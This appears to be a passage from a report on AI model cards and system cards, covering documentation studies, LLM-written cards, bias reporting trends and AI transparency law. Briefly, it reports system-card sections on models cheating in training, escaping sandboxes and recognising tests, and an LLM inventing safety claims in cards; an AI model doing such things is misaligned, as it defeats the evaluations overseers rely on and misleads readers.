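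A much larger study, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found that popular models have longer cards. It compared the most downloaded 10% of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. Card length was also the most useful feature for predicting which group a model belonged to. The study wasn't an experiment, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that long cards cause downloads. A well-known laboratory may attract users by its name and also have staff to write documentation, and a developer whose model becomes popular has more reason to improve the card.

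Length is also a poor guide to whether a card contains warnings. Wu and colleagues examined 18 popular cards closely and found that 17 had sample code for running the model, but only 12 had anything on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. If users do reward documentation, they may mainly be rewarding instructions that save them time, which would give developers little reason to publish error rates for each group.

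### Why developers leave sections out

Bhat and colleagues concluded that documentation was usually an afterthought, which teams neglected for more pressing concerns such as releasing a product quickly. They thought reminders would work better while people were still building the model. Their tool, DocML, adds a panel to JupyterLab, a program in which many data scientists write and run their code. The panel lists the sections of a model card, explains what belongs in each and links to good examples. DocML points out any empty sections when the user tries to export the card. It also links parts of the card to the code they describe, which makes outdated statements easier to find.

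The researchers tested DocML with 16 people who had shared at least one model before, and randomly gave the tool to half of them. Everyone first learned about model cards. Each participant then got some code and a poor model card that contradicted the code in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card to match.

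Three of the eight people in the DocML group added something about ethics, such as the fact that the model used race as an input, and nobody in the other group did. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, random assignment would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. And because of a technical fault, one of the three got access to the tool only at the end of the second task, so the tool is unlikely to explain what that person wrote. The DocML group was no better at correcting the card, fixing nine of the 24 planted contradictions while the other group fixed ten.

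The experiment was also a poor test of reminders, as Bhat and colleagues acknowledge, because both groups had just been told about model cards. It also couldn't show whether people would keep using the tool at work, under a deadline and unobserved. The comparison group's behaviour is still informative, because they knew what a model card should contain and yet spent their time on things like training settings and performance scores.

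Developers of newer models may not know what to write even when they have the time. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had documented generative AI models on open-source platforms. Some questioned whether the norms of responsible AI applied to open-source work. The interviewees also struggled to work out which properties of a model they could feasibly measure, and found that the available tests often failed to capture what the model could do or what harm it might cause. People often disagree about whether a paragraph is biased, which makes bias in generated text harder to measure than the accuracy of a smile detector.

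They were also unsure whose job it was to write the card. Developers often train someone else's model further for a new purpose, and others may then modify the result. The original developer cannot foresee every later use, while the later developer may know little about the original training data. Copying the old card isn't safe, because further training can change a model's behaviour. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some modified versions were 21 times as likely as the original to produce toxic content. The 2019 template has an entry for who built the model, but it assumes a single answer.

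### Can language models write the cards?

If developers lack the time to write model cards, software could do it. In the 2022 data, 85% of the environmental impact sections already came from tools that trained the model and then wrote part of its card. This works well for carbon emissions because the tool can track them during training.

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tried using large language models for the whole card. They first had one of Google's Gemini models rearrange 48 existing Hugging Face cards to fit a version of the 2019 template. This would deal with the problem of the 97 headings, and it mostly worked. The typical rearranged card kept 93.8% of the original information, and only 1.9% of the subsections contained something that belonged elsewhere.

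But about 10% of the subsections contained invented or misread information, and the errors clustered in the parts that need judgement. Fifteen of the 48 cards had such errors under ethical considerations, and 15 under intended users. Gemini often invented intended users the developer had not listed. For one model, it added general claims about safety practices that were not in the original card. Readers may rely on such claims, which makes them worse than an empty section.

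The researchers then deleted the original cards and had a newer Gemini model write replacements from the other files and any published papers. They told it to cite a source for every statement and to write "Insufficient information" where the sources lacked the information. Just over half of the new cards (54%) were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate subsection. Quality depended most on whether a research paper was available. All 48 models were among the most popular on the site and had cards of at least 1,000 words, so the method would probably do worse on the obscure, undocumented models that need it most.

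Software that writes model cards could make them tidier and fill in many of the factual sections, if someone who knows the model checks the result. It would do less to prompt the thinking that filling in a card was supposed to encourage. It also cannot report error rates for older women or darker-skinned men if nobody has measured them, and the right entry is then "Insufficient information". Software could run the missing tests too, but only on test data labelled for those groups.

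## What became of the model card for general-purpose AI models?

The smile detector and the toxicity classifier each did one job. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, answers questions, writes code, reads charts and does many other things that its developer never specified. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes one such model as well suited to "users, developers, and enterprises", which covers almost everyone.

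### Why the 2019 template fits badly

A developer who cannot list a model's uses also cannot list everyone it might affect, or decide which kind of error would hurt them most. Several sections of the model card template depend on this information.

Free text is also hard to score. A smile detector is either right or wrong about each photograph, so a tester can count its errors for men and for women. To find out whether a language model writes worse job references for women, someone first has to decide what makes a reference worse, and then a person or another model has to grade thousands of them.

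The results also depend on how the tester sets up the model. On a test of reading complex charts, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 77.0% without software tools. With tools, they scored 88.7% and 88.3%, so Gemini's lead shrank from 7.5 points to 0.4. The wording of the prompt can also affect the results. Testing ten tasks in ten languages under three settings would mean 300 combinations, and splitting the results by group would add more.

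Most people use a model only through a product with safeguards around it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos. Testing the model without safeguards would give one result, but the two products may respond very differently to a question about viruses.

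Mitchell and colleagues wrote that their sections were "not intended to be complete or exhaustive", let developers define the intended uses as broadly as they liked, and said the framework could document any trained model. A developer can therefore add a section on safeguards or weapons and still follow the template. This flexibility is less help with disaggregated evaluation, the main point of the paper, because it doesn't show a developer how to split the results of a general-purpose model.

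Measuring results by group is harder for a general-purpose model, but it is possible. Testers can send a model the same request in different dialects, or with different names in it, and compare the answers. Jigsaw's researchers did something similar when they varied the identity terms in their template sentences. When a card for a general-purpose model has no results by group, the developer's priorities probably explain the omission more than the difficulty of testing does.

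### From model card to system card

The card for GPT-3, which OpenAI posted on GitHub in September 2020, was still recognisably a model card. OpenAI credited the 2019 paper as the card's inspiration and briefly covered the model's date and type, intended users, training data and limitations. It also warned that the model would produce stereotyped and prejudiced content.

In March 2023 OpenAI published a 60-page system card for GPT-4, which covered what the model might do in much more detail than a model card but gave much less information about how OpenAI had made it. The system card compared an early version of the model with the one that OpenAI launched after safety training. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful behaviour out of the model, on subjects from disinformation to chemical weapons. OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training method and the make-up of its training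 data, citing competition and safety.

Procope and colleagues at Meta had already proposed the name "system card" in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022) for a document explaining how a whole AI system works, which may contain several models. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the term now means a report on a model together with its safeguards and deployment, and these reports have kept growing. The 2019 paper recommended one or two pages, but Anthropic's card for Fable 5, released in June 2026, has 319, according to the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The next one, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, has more than 200, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

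Google has kept the name "model card" and a shorter format. Its public index, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, listed more than 50 in November 2026. Google puts the safety tests for its largest models in a separate document, such as the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose table of contents lists sections beyond page 90.

### Two current documents and the nine sections

The table compares the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, from August 2026, with Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2, from November. The details of Anthropic's card come from *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these system cards section by section.

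| Section | Gemini 3.7 Flash model card | Fable 5.2 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Basic facts; architecture in an earlier card | One model in two versions |
| Intended use | A few broad examples; banned uses in an earlier card | Tighter safeguards on Fable than on Mythos |
| Factors | Text, images and languages, but no groups of people | Mainly types of risk |
| Metrics | Benchmark scores; safety scores only as changes from the last model | Scores, expert ratings and risk thresholds |
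| Evaluation data | Names of benchmarks; methods on a separate page | Expert exercises, automated audits, pilot use |
| Training data | In an earlier card | Summary, much as in earlier cards |
| Quantitative analyses | No results by group, single or combined | Results by risk, some from outside testers |
| Ethical considerations | Content safety and child safety tests | Chapters on safeguards and on agents |
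| Caveats | Brief general warnings; more in an earlier card | Weaknesses of particular tests and of the model's judgement |
| **New:** dangerous capabilities | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research | Biology, hacking, AI research |
| **New:** alignment | Stealth and awareness of being tested | Cheating in training, sandbox escapes, honesty |
| **New:** model welfare | None | A welfare assessment of the model itself |

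Google's card still has headings for most of the nine sections, but many have little under them. Readers have to go to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the training data, hardware, acceptable uses and safety policies. Google has done this before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for known limitations, and Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card. This avoids repetition when two models are alike, but a reader three models later can't easily tell which of the old limitations still apply.

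The safety scores are hard to use for a different reason, which is that the card gives the change between models but not either model's actual rate. On Google's automated test of text answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash broke the safety policies 1.17 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.6 Flash. A rise from 1% to 2.17% would more than double the violations, while a rise from 20% to 21.17% would increase them by only about 6%. Google DeepMind says staff reviewed the cases where the newer model did worse and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.

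The new material is more informative. Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 3.7 Flash could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of the experts testing it got accurate, usable information for every step of both scenarios, which was enough to reach an "alert threshold". Google DeepMind judged that the model fell short of the "critical capability level", at which stronger precautions apply, because the average results were modest and the experts had to steer it. The testers also found that the model could correctly tell when it was in a test, though it could not get around the test's restrictions. This problem did not exist in 2019 for models like the paper's smile detector, which cannot change their behaviour in response to being tested.

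Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 describes a similar exercise, in which 13 of 16 people working on a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed it. The 2019 template asked developers to explain their decision thresholds, such as the one a classifier uses to tell smiles from frowns. The same explanation would be useful for the threshold that separates acceptable models from dangerous ones.

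The system card also includes findings from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, and from the UK's AI Security Institute. These findings partly provide the outside checks that Mitchell and colleagues wanted, although Anthropic still writes and publishes the card.

The drawback is that hardly anyone can read a whole card. Mowshowitz covers mainly what is new in each one, and the reviewer of the 319-page card admits to skipping parts. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would consult its card, but those people are unlikely to get through a document that experienced reviewers skim.

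### Do developers still report on bias?

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) checked what developers publish about their models' effects on people. They collected 186 reports released with new models, including model cards, system cards, technical papers and blog posts, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the sources on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, differences in performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no mention of the topic, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the test.

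Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers selected the reports. They found the outside studies by searching for work on these seven topics, so most had a detailed test to describe, but they counted a developer's report even if it covered none of the topics. The low score for developers is the more useful finding, and it may even be too high. The quarterly scores for the 186 release reports average about 0.56, so the 0.77 may include reports that developers published later.

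Reporting on bias has declined. The average score, combining the quarterly scores by year, was 0.94 in 2022, 0.87 in 2023, 0.58 in 2024 and 0.57 in the first nine months of 2025. New developers who publish very little could cause such a fall even if existing developers reported as much as before. But the researchers also found a decline across successive models from the same company. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release, and the researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. The score recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter they covered, though that quarter had only 11 models.

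Reporting on differences in performance between groups, the topic closest to disaggregated evaluation, shows no clear trend. Its average score from 2023 to 2025 was about 0.7, which is below the score for a vague mention. The study measured whether developers reported a test and in how much detail, but not how good the test was.

The researchers also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One company interviewee said bias wasn't a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content got more attention, which one interviewee linked to companies' fear for their reputations. This fits the weakness in the paper's market argument, that the people harmed are often not the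 buyers.

Several researchers have proposed additions to the model card. EvalCards would summarise, in a standard form, which evaluations a developer ran and how. Fairness Cards would do the same for fairness tests. Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards in 2025 to record the context of an audit, such as who carried it out and what access they had.

### Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

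Until recently, developers of general-purpose models could decide when to publish a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one, and told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow. The first version of that card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), is dated 16 April, three weeks after the public started using the model. In it, Google promised a fuller report later and described the main training data as "a large-scale, diverse collection of data".

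Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called Google's card meagre and worrisome. Google replied that it would release a more complete safety report "once per model family", according to Fortune. Bankston feared this would leave out versions that Google had trained further for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Experts also complained about Meta's card for Llama 4, which was about as short. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a "frontier model".

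Google published the fuller report on Gemini 2.5 that June. Google's later practice has been better than Bankston feared, at least for some models. Gemini 3.7 Flash, an update within an existing family, still got its own card and dangerous-capability results, and a separate safety report. But a company can put off documentation just when outsiders most want to see it by calling a release "experimental" or "not frontier".

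### What the law requires

California has made some model card disclosures mandatory. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the day they deploy a new model or a substantially changed version of an old one, they must publish a transparency report on their website. The report must give the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

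SB 53 lets a developer put the required report in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", but doesn't require either format. This report is public, which would make it harder to repeat the three-week delay in publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. The report doesn't have to include any results by group.

US federal purchasing rules come closer to requiring a card. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which lists model, system or data cards among the basic documents that agencies should obtain from a company selling a language model, along with the company's acceptable use policy and guidance for users. The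 cards should summarise the training process, the known risks and the benchmark scores. The company gives this material to the buying agency and need not publish it. The bias the memorandum addresses is mainly political, and it does not make error rates for women or Black users a condition of sale.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that resemble a model card without requiring one. The term appears only in a recital, part of the non-binding introduction, which encourages developers of free and open-source AI components to adopt practices "such as model cards and data sheets". The binding rules for general-purpose models are in Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, and they divide the information among three audiences:

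- The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing, computing power and energy use.
- Companies that build the model into their own products must get enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.
- The public gets a summary of the content used to train the model.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The third duty applies either way. The summary can reveal things that model cards leave out. The summary for Google's *Gemma 4*, an open model, includes a question about whether the developer used data from its other products, and Google's answer mentions people's chats with the Gemini app.

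Developers must also tell the authorities how they looked for identifiable biases in their data, where applicable. They do not have to report the model's performance by group, even privately. If companies test for bias mainly when regulation forces them, as the interviewee told Reuel and colleagues, these rules are unlikely to reverse the decline.

The Act's rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, is much closer to the 2019 proposal, but it doesn't cover general-purpose models as such. The maker of a high-risk system must give customers instructions that include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific groups of people it is intended for. The EU originally set this rule to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model would have to measure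 performance for those groups itself, because Article 53 doesn't require the model's developer to do so.
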